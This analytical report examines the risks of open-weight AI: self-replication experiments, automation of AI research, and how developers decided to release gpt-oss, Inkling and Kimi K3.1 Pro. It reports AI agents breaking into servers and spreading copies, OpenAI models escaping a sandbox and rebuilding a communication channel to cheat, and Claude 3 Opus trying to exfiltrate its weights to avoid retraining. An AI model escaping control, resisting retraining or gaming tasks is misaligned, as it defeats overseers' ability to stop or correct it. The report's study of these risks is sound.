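Closed models improved very fast on the same task. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 matched the small Qwen model at 33 percent. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves.

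Installing the copy was often harder than breaking into the server. Opus 4.5 took over the server in every run it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 16 percent of those runs. This fits AISI's finding that models struggle most with the later stages. Air and colleagues attribute many of the open models' failures to slow transfers and to agents running out of context, which better harnesses might fix.

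They also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same on a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same on one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, stored its login details where an intruder could find them, and had a chip powerful enough to run the model. Few servers on the internet have such chips, and the agents never had to look for one that does. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world.

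| Part | RepliBench | Fudan, 2025 | Palisade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Separate tasks | Already in the system's own folder | On the agent's machine, or downloaded |
| Obtaining computers and money | Separate tasks | Researchers supplied the login details | Break into a named server; no money needed |
| Installing a working copy | Separate tasks | Tested | Tested |
| Persisting | Separate tasks | Some trials of avoiding shutdown | Not tested |

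Copies spread only if each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone shuts it down. If a copy finds *n* suitable servers in its lifetime and succeeds on each with probability *p*, it makes *n* × *p* new copies on average. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of one in three, each copy would have to find more than three suitable servers on average.

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If a copy lasts that long and finds a suitable server every two days, it can try five servers. At the experiment's 33% success rate, it makes about 1.7 new copies, and the population grows. If it finds only one server a month, it makes about 0.1, and the copies soon die out. The experiment measured the success rate on easy servers but not how often an agent would find one, so its results don't show which outcome is more likely.

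### Persistence outside a test

Persistence matters most to the fear of losing control, and it has the least evidence behind it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a newer test by the Shanghai AI Laboratory that begins to address this gap. An agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down to reclaim resources. Such a process is much easier to withstand than a person who has realised what is happening and wants to stop it.

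The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of what tests leave out. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find information that would help them cheat. CSIS, drawing on a timeline of the incident, describes an earlier episode that is more relevant to persistence. Weeks before the attack, models in training were mistakenly given impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

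In most of the Fudan and Palisade experiments, researchers told the agents to replicate, and no human defender fought back in any of them. At OpenAI, agents pursuing a goal other than replication got around a real countermeasure by rebuilding something that people had just closed, which is close to what a replicating model would need to do. The incident makes it harder to dismiss persistence as something models do only when asked.

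But it wasn't replication. Nothing in CSIS's account suggests the models copied their own weights. They were closed models running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them all.

A model must also try to replicate, and AISI had seen no model do so spontaneously as of its report, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Researchers can provoke such attempts, however. Air and colleagues cite an experiment with Claude 3 Opus, which its developers had fine-tuned on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, it tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. A finding like this matters more for a closed model, which would have to act against its developer's wishes, than for an open one, which a person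 can tell to replicate.

### When the weights are already public

To replicate, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from the company that guards them. Without the weights, it could only copy its agent harness to another machine, and the copy would still depend on the developer's servers. If the developer turned those servers off, the original and all its copies would stop together. Pan and his colleagues chose downloadable models for this reason.

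An agent running on an open-weight model can replicate without stealing the weights, because they are public. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from its own machine, though nobody had suggested this. A copy can also use a public site to replace lost files, or to avoid sending more than 100 gigabytes out of a network where someone might notice.

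Public weights also let anyone launch a copy on purpose. Criminals already use worms, and a worm that can find new flaws by itself would be more useful to them. Renting a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs only $1 to $2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues. Launching a copy takes much less skill than building one, and the person who launches it may not be able to stop it later.

The developer can't switch off copies that other people run, but cloud companies can close accounts, and the owner of a hacked server can disconnect it. Large data transfers and unexpected use of expensive chips are clues that a copy is running, although they look much like the ordinary activity of companies that work with AI. Each copy must be shut down separately by whoever controls the machine it is on. Even if defenders removed every running copy, someone could download the weights and start again the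 same day.

Several public models can already install copies of themselves on easy targets, so releasing another with the same skill adds little risk. The first open model able to find suitable machines and keep control of them would add more.

### Two reasons to think openness matters less

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). The framework deliberately omits loss of control from its list of risks. Tse, Galeev and colleagues write that "there is no substantial evidence" that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

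Open models have been able to copy themselves in a laboratory since 2024, but there is no widely known case of one spreading out of control. The best-documented case of AI agents escaping their limits involved closed models at OpenAI. If loss of control starts inside the companies with the strongest systems, publishing weaker models may contribute little to the risk.

But the absence of evidence is weak reassurance. Tse and colleagues warn that developers of open models cannot monitor deployments or trace misuse, so a small outbreak could easily go unreported. Palisade's experiment also provides some direct evidence that public weights make replication easier, since even the strongest closed models could make copies only of an open one. It doesn't show that replication would lead to a loss of control. Tse and colleagues are cautious about that claim, and Z.ai has a commercial interest in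 their caution.

Scott Alexander's reason is that stronger systems will help defend against dangerous open models. In Astral Codex Ten, he estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones and expects this to continue. If the closed models are aligned (they reliably do what their developers intend), they will have six months to warn people about a dangerous open model and help plan a defence. He expects defenders to have the advantage after that. If the big companies can't align their own models, he thinks open weights will not be what causes disaster.

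Palisade's figures support the first step. On the same easy server, the best closed model succeeded in 81 percent of runs and the best open one in 33 percent. Opus's success rate rose from 16 to 81 percent in three months, so a six-month lead can be a large advantage.

His conclusion depends on the closed models being aligned, and he says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. The July incident is evidence against assuming they are aligned. A strong closed model also protects only the machines whose owners use it, and a replicating agent can look for the others. Defenders with better models could make suitable servers rarer, which, by the earlier calculation, might be enough to stop the copies spreading. They could leave some servers unrepaired as long as they repaired them faster than the copies found new ones.

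Alexander's argument is about AI takeover, and on that question it is fairly strong. Mediocre copies surviving on neglected servers would be a lasting nuisance, and perhaps a serious criminal tool, but they couldn't take control of anything. The argument is less reassuring about the damage they could do in the meantime.

### A copy that pays its way

A hypothetical open model rents a server for $36 a day, in the middle of Palisade's price range, and earns $60 a day from small programming jobs. It saves $24 a day, so after about eleven days it can pay a week's rent on a second server and start a copy there. The copy finds its own jobs, and nobody helps either model. But both use ordinary accounts with one cloud company and keep no backups, so they would disappear if an employee closed the accounts.

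This model obtains weights and money and installs working copies, but whether it persists depends on how we read the definition at the start of this section. "Keep them running without human help" could mean running unaided or surviving human opposition, as in METR's account of rogue replication. The model meets the first standard but not the second, because it would not survive the first attempt to stop it.

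If the concern is loss of control, the better test is whether a model can survive attempts to shut it down, and this model can't. But copies are easy to shut down only if somebody notices them. A cloud company has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and causes no trouble, and by the time it did, the copies might be running at several companies. The number of copies can also grow even if each one is easy to remove, for example if defenders take two weeks to find each copy and every copy starts two more in that time.

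A threshold could be based on the number of copies over time instead of whether one copy survives. Testers would remove the model's refusals, give it one server and a fixed sum of money, and let it operate on a simulated internet with shops, employers and cloud companies. A team of people would search for copies and shut down every one they found. The model would cross the threshold if the number of working copies was still growing after 30 days.

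Two assessors could agree on that count but disagree about whether the simulation was fair, since its builders would decide how many servers were badly defended and how easily a model could find paid work. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to make tests of the most dangerous abilities fully realistic. Nobody should run this test on the real internet, because a model that passed would already be out of control there.

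## Automation of AI research

A model that can do AI research might build a stronger one, whereas a model that only spreads from server to server stays about as capable as it was at launch. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as possible but not inevitable, and reports that the company hasn't reached it. OpenAI has also written that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

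Partial automation is already routine at both companies, so a threshold has to specify how much automation is too much. Different developers measure this by the tasks AI does, the staff it could replace, or how much it speeds up progress.

### Tasks, staff and speed

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level is full automation of AI research, and OpenAI names two signs of it. One is an agent that does research better than human scientists. The other is "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, happening five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

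An online essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or specify how many months count as several. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the threshold has been met, and self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's system card with no outside evaluators. The delay built into the threshold's wording seems at least as serious. If "several" means three, a company progressing at five times the 2024 pace would make as much progress as it would have made in fifteen months at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that it had met this indicator of the Critical level.

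Anthropic sets a lower threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, but the doubling must be due to AI. Applying this threshold therefore requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines two capability levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

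| Threshold | What it requires | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The effect of a mid-career engineer for every researcher, compared with 2024 | Staff added |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | One system's ability, or speed |
| Anthropic | A sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI | Speed and its cause |
| Google, acceleration | Progress "substantially" faster than historical rates | Speed |
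| Google, automation | Full automation of any team working on AI capabilities | Staff replaced |
| Greenblatt, for open release | Algorithmic progress about 1.5 times faster | Speed of one part of progress |

A company could pass one of these tests and fail another. If agents took over all the programming at a laboratory whose chips already run experiments day and night, the programmers would have much less to do, but the experiments would finish no sooner. An AI system that discovered one much better training method might speed up progress without replacing anybody.

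Even the speed thresholds aren't directly comparable. AI models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If each accounts for half of normal progress and algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, overall progress would be only 1.25 times as fast. Greenblatt's limit would then be much lower than Anthropic's.

A developer also can't observe a speed-up until it has used the model in its own research. Google plans to rely partly on such internal evidence, because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into this research than it does. That assumption may not hold for a small company that publishes weights. The company might see little speed-up because it has few chips, while a richer laboratory that downloads the model sees a much larger one.

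### Time horizons and whole projects

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In May, it estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

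METR estimates the horizon by comparing a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to show where its limit lies. If only five tasks took a person longer than 16 hours, for example, a third success would raise the model's score on them from 40 to 60 percent. The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes halting development when the horizon reaches two months, or about 330 hours of full-time work. Nobody could apply this rule yet, because it would require tasks some twenty times longer than those METR can measure reliably.

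A time horizon also doesn't measure the choice of what to work on. Kirgis and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they show that a system can do the engineering and still produce research that experts on the question reject.

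### Code written and work delegated

Claude writes about 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As a result, human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the slower parts of a process limit how much is gained by speeding up another part. If researchers ask Claude for thousands of lines that they would never have written themselves, its share of the code also rises, even if the research goes no faster.

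OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" by September, as planned. By this OpenAI means a system that works under people's direction and can finish well-defined pieces of research, some of which would keep an experienced researcher busy for days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the tenth who used the most were each using more than $7,000.

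These figures measure activity. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 days of agent work don't replace 3.1 researchers. Some of that work may be useless, and people have to supervise the rest. In the six months to July, humans had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers ran more experiments than ever in August, but OpenAI also had more chips by then. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

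### What "leads 26 percent" means

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure in September, the R&D Automation Index. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

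To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method across companies.

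It is tempting to read the index as a measure of speed. Suppose a project takes 100 days and 26 days of work vanish, with no change to the rest. The project now takes 74 days, so progress is

100 ÷ 74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. This is the most that could be gained from removing 26 percent of the working time, and it is well short of a doubling.

But Anthropic built the index from kinds of task, some of which take far longer than others, so it doesn't measure a share of working time. People also still spend time on the tasks Claude leads, because they have to give instructions and check the results, and Claude saves time on tasks it doesn't lead. If the 26 days of work that Claude leads took no time, and another 64 days of collaborative work took half as long, the 100-day project would take 42 days and progress would be 2.4 times as fast. If people still needed half the usual time for the tasks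 Claude leads, and saved no time on other tasks, progress would be only 1.15 times as fast.

A reader of Redwood Research's blog raised a deeper problem with such measures: having AI changes what work a company does. Researchers might try a hundred minor ideas because agents make them easy to test. The agents would then do a large share of the work, but much of it would be work the company had previously been right to skip.

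### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of overall progress attributable to AI, and estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. The post takes the observed gain to be about fourfold, so Anthropic's estimate implies that employees would have to work 40 times as fast. Its author guesses that about five times as fast would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to imply about eight.

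The disagreement affects what a fourfold gain would mean. In the last column below, each doubling of working speed is assumed to multiply progress by the same factor.

| Estimate | Working speed needed to double progress | Progress if staff work 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.3 times |

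None of these reaches a factor of 2, but the first two would exceed a limit of 1.5. Whether staff worked four times as fast is also uncertain, as the "if" in the post's title suggests.

Another approach is to measure how quickly finished models improve. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's own results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic fitted a trend whose slope could change at a chosen model. Progress became 1.86 times as fast with the slope changing at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast with it changing at Opus 4.6, released a few months later. The choice of model therefore determines whether the estimate falls just short of a doubling or far exceeds it. The higher figure depends heavily on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which is too short a period to show a sustained speed-up.

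The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published after Anthropic reported its own finding. METR interviewed staff and had access to internal data and unreleased models' scores. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

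If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, or about 1.24 or 2.6 times at the ends of METR's range. Anthropic could therefore be just short of its own threshold or past it. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as a cause. If algorithms account for half of normal progress, as assumed earlier, even the low end would roughly meet Greenblatt's limit. But improvement on well-specified tasks may overstate progress on messier work, which time horizons don't measure either.

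Anthropic appears to be much further from a threshold based on AI replacing staff. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

The baseline pace also matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on its index had already sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models arrived. If Anthropic's progress followed the same pattern, twice its pace after that speed-up would be nearly four times its pace before. The 2024 speed-up probably owed more to new training methods than to AI doing research, so Anthropic's condition about the cause is useful, even though it is so hard to check.

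In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing shared capability thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that avoids the question of cause. OpenAI published its own figures, but outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Verification would be easier for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can calculate its perplexity on a text of their choice, but a good score wouldn't show that the model can do research.

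### What open release would add

Openly releasing a model that can automate AI research would let anyone with enough computing power use it to build stronger models. Google warns that unrestricted access to a model at its automation threshold could let such an actor quickly reach capabilities far beyond Google's other thresholds. The harm might therefore come from a later model that nobody outside the group that built it had tested. Z.ai's staff made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 through further training alone, and a model that could do such work by itself would let many more groups make similar gains.

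Users could also run the research without supervision. Anthropic checks its agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power it needs. Someone with downloaded weights could skip such checks and use the saved computing power for more research.

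Published weights may also reveal training advances. They show how a model is built, and other developers can train their own models on its answers, though they don't get the original data or training code. Developers consider such knowledge valuable. For example, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

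Keeping a model closed only partly prevents others from using it to automate AI research. Customers can already use closed models to write code for AI research, and the model's developer would often struggle to distinguish that from other programming. Open weights make the most difference to groups that closed developers refuse to serve and groups that want to change the model itself.

Publishing the weights could also help safety researchers. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can work on safety, and open weights would make that help available outside the large companies. However, the current use of computing power suggests that most of the benefit would go to other research. In one week in July, Anthropic devoted about 12 percent of its computing power for AI-driven research to safety. It calls this a conservative estimate, and safety work often needs fewer chips. Outside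 users might choose differently, but commercial laboratories would have the same reasons to work mostly on capabilities.

### Whether computing power is the real limit

The main reply is that computing power is scarcer than research skill. Suppose a leading company can run 1,000 large experiments a month and a newcomer can run 10. If a downloaded model doubled what the newcomer learned from each experiment, the newcomer would learn as much from 10 experiments as it previously could from 20, which would still leave it far behind the leading company.

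OpenAI's experience gives this some support. On 7 August, it restricted Astra, its strongest model, to more secure research environments. In the following week, some of its training work used 59 percent less computing power on Astra-class models, but increased use on other models offset about 85 percent of that decline. OpenAI also thinks that computing power may become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink.

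Running AI research agents is comparatively cheap. If 100 researchers each used $600 of computing a day for 250 days, the yearly cost would be $15 million, compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs to train. The experiments that the agents propose are more expensive to run. However, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, so a group with few chips could gradually do more with them.

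A second reply is that anyone with enough chips will build their own models. This is true of the largest companies, which would gain little from downloading a competitor's model unless it was better than theirs, but it is less convincing for governments, cloud companies and laboratories that have plenty of chips but weaker models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in a May 2026 headline that leading laboratories didn't yet use most of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest is used for other work, but its owners could move some of it to AI research if a downloaded model made that worthwhile.

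Such an owner gains the difference between the open model and the best one it could otherwise use. If its own model sped up research by a factor of 1.3 and the open model by a factor of 1.6, a year of using the open model would add about three and a half months of progress, measured at the pace of research without AI. That could matter a great deal to a laboratory close to the lead, though hardly at all to one years behind.

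Google also expects acceleration to come more from models built into a company's research workflow than from the weights alone. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the company's internal tools, code or experimental records. This makes the computing-power argument fairly strong for small groups but much weaker for large organisations, which can build their own workflow. Full automation would weaken it further, because the model could build the missing tools.

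### Tests of open-weight models

No public test appears to have measured how much an open-weight model speeds up AI research. In its August 2025 model card, OpenAI rated gpt-oss below its High level for self-improvement, but developers have since released much stronger open models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models lag the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap also held for AI research, then by about February 2027 an open model could match what Anthropic was using in October 2026. But the gap differs between skills, as Kimi K3's poor results on exploits showed, and Anthropic may have been using unreleased models.

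Before publishing an open model, a developer could use it to repeat Kirgis and colleagues' study, giving the agents many more unpublished questions and having the researchers who posed them judge the results. This would show which research tasks the model can do, but not how much it would speed up a laboratory's progress.

To measure speed, testers could give two equally skilled teams the same number of chips and ask them to improve the same small model for a month. One team would use the model being considered for release, and the other would use the best open model already available. The difference between their results would be a direct estimate of what the release adds. Testers would need to repeat the comparison with different numbers of chips, because a team with few chips might gain almost nothing from a better model while a team with thousands gained a lot.

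## How developers have decided whether to release weights

Some developers decide whether to release a model's weights by comparing it with the best open model already available, which shows what the release would add. Others consider only what the new model can do.

An absolute rule forbids releasing any model that can do a certain thing, such as guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A relative rule forbids releasing a model that gives people more help than they can already get. Suppose a new model helps 30 percent of novices finish a laboratory task, and the best open model helps 28 percent. An absolute rule with a limit of 25 percent would block the release, but a relative rule would probably allow it because the gain is small. If the limit were 40 percent and the best open model helped only 10 percent, the absolute rule would allow the release even though the new model helps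 three times as many novices.

Under an absolute rule, a developer can end up withholding a model to no effect, because people can download something just as capable. A relative rule lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone else. Its effect also depends heavily on which models the developer uses for comparison. Closed models are usually stronger than open ones, so a developer that compares its model with the best closed models can release much more than one that uses the best open models.

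### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both rules before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused harmful requests, which reveals little about the risk of a model whose weights anyone can modify. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a more demanding test, malicious fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking and then tested them. OpenAI kept the weights of these copies private.

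The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from that threshold and they doubted a little more training would change this.

For biology, the researchers trained a copy of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, taught it to use a web browser better, and gave it biology problems to practise on. Early trials had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's closed model o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained another copy on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the test. They also tested it on five practice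 networks.

The absolute part of the test relied on o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High level in both fields. A model weaker than o3 should therefore be below High too. For the relative part, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
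| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Clearly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional capture-the-flag exercises | Lower | Not compared |
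| Practice networks | Both 0 percent without hints | Not compared |

The training raised several biology scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use a browser. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. When the researchers tested the ordinary version of gpt-oss without a browser, another open model usually scored about as well.

The hacking scores barely changed. The original model had never refused these exercises, so removing refusals did not help, and browsing helped only about 4 percent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, trouble using tools and stopping too early. The researchers tried several other ways to raise the scores, but none added more than four percentage points.

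OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to open models' capabilities in biology but would not advance them much. These findings contributed to its decision to publish.

The absolute part of this reasoning depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 percent chance that o3 could already give novices significant help with biological weapons. If he was right, showing that a model was no better than o3 did little to show that it was safe. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned copy was about as good as o3, which left no margin for error in OpenAI's judgement.

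The relative part didn't cover hacking, and later results suggest that gpt-oss did raise the level of hacking ability among open models. It scored 49.5 percent on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, while DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 35.5 percent, according to a table from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, gpt-oss scored 42.2 percent and the DeepSeek model 36.0. A strict relative rule might have stopped the release, but OpenAI could accept the increase under an absolute rule because it considered every model it had tested to be well below High in hacking.

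Small differences between models are also hard to measure. OpenAI's text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test had 101 questions. If two equally good models each have a 40 percent chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent, chance alone can produce a gap of 13 points. Testers could therefore find "no clear difference" when a new model is really ten points better, though asking each question many times can reduce this problem.

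OpenAI gave its own model an advantage in these comparisons by fine-tuning it but not the other open models, which makes the relative finding more convincing. If an ordinary copy of Kimi K2 does as well as a copy of gpt-oss trained for the worst case, gpt-oss probably adds little.

### Inkling and the models already public

On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and audio. The company wrote in its launch post that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. It therefore based its decision mainly on whether publishing the weights would add "material incremental risk" to that of existing open models, as its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains.

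Thinking Machines ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tested the model's abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect that it was being tested. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and conversations with vulnerable people. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the models to estimate their worst-case abilities, and concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

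Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports the same conclusion and mentions testing versions with refusals suppressed. But its safety section gives no scores for biology or hacking, so readers can't tell how large an increase the company would have considered material.

Thinking Machines calls it "important but not sufficient" that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability. It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. A model that can examine a photograph of a failed experiment might help a beginner more than a text-only model with the same knowledge. The cost of running a model matters too. Even in compressed form, Inkling needs 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has. A smaller model with the same dangerous ability would make it available to many more people, even if the model scored no higher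 on any test. The company also made a lighter version, Inkling-Small, and published its weights only after further testing, as it had promised in Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

The relative rule probably affected the decision, because a rule against publishing models that outperform virologists on written tests would have stopped the release. GLM-5.2 had been public for about a month and scored slightly higher than Inkling on the text-only virology test, so Inkling seems to have added little in that area. The weakness of this argument is that developers may have released those earlier models without much care, as Z.ai's lack of a safety framework for GLM-5.2 suggests.

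A relative test also does not account for how open models help developers build later models. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training.

For more capable models, the company proposes to widen access in stages, starting, for example, with monitored access or access for vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It might later publish a model it had held back if defences had improved enough. It doesn't specify what evidence would justify each step.

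### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models

Moonshot AI chose a more permissive baseline for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026 and published in early November. According to The Indian Express, the company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Despite the word "absolute", this rule is relative, because it compares a new model with the best existing ones, which are closed. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than the most advanced proprietary models.

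Moonshot tried to limit that ability by removing hacking-related data from the training material and the model's practice environments, while keeping general programming. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

On a test with 200 problems, those scores would mean that the filtered model solves 162 instead of 181. It fails twice as often but still solves about nine-tenths as many. The scores also don't measure how well the published model would perform if someone trained it on hacking data, which is the kind of question OpenAI tried to answer for gpt-oss. An attacker with enough data might recover much of the difference.

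The measures may have had only a modest effect because filtering K3.1 Pro's new training data would not remove what the earlier Kimi K3 had already learned. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. General programming skill probably also helps with hacking. Moonshot reports an ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro that is more than twice Kimi K3's.

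OpenAI had a similar result with biology. It cut several biological datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without those cuts.

The results that Moonshot published show how much the baseline matters:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3, open | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, open | GPT-6 Astra, closed |
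|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | Not reported | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | Not reported | 42.4 |
| Moonshot's internal test | 81.0 | 57.1 | 85.7 | Not reported |

K3.1 Pro is well behind GPT-6 Astra, so it satisfies Moonshot's rule. It would have been less likely to pass against the baseline Thinking Machines used, because it scored 20 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The DeepSeek score suggests that K3.1 Pro may not be the best open model at every kind of hacking, but that is a single result on a test only Moonshot can run.

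There is a reasonable argument for comparing an open model with closed ones. If defenders have had access to a stronger closed model for months, they have had time to find and repair many of the flaws that attackers could exploit with the open model. But attackers have not had the same access, because closed models have safeguards and companies limit the versions that are best at hacking to approved users. Releasing the weights of a somewhat weaker model could therefore still give attackers new capabilities.

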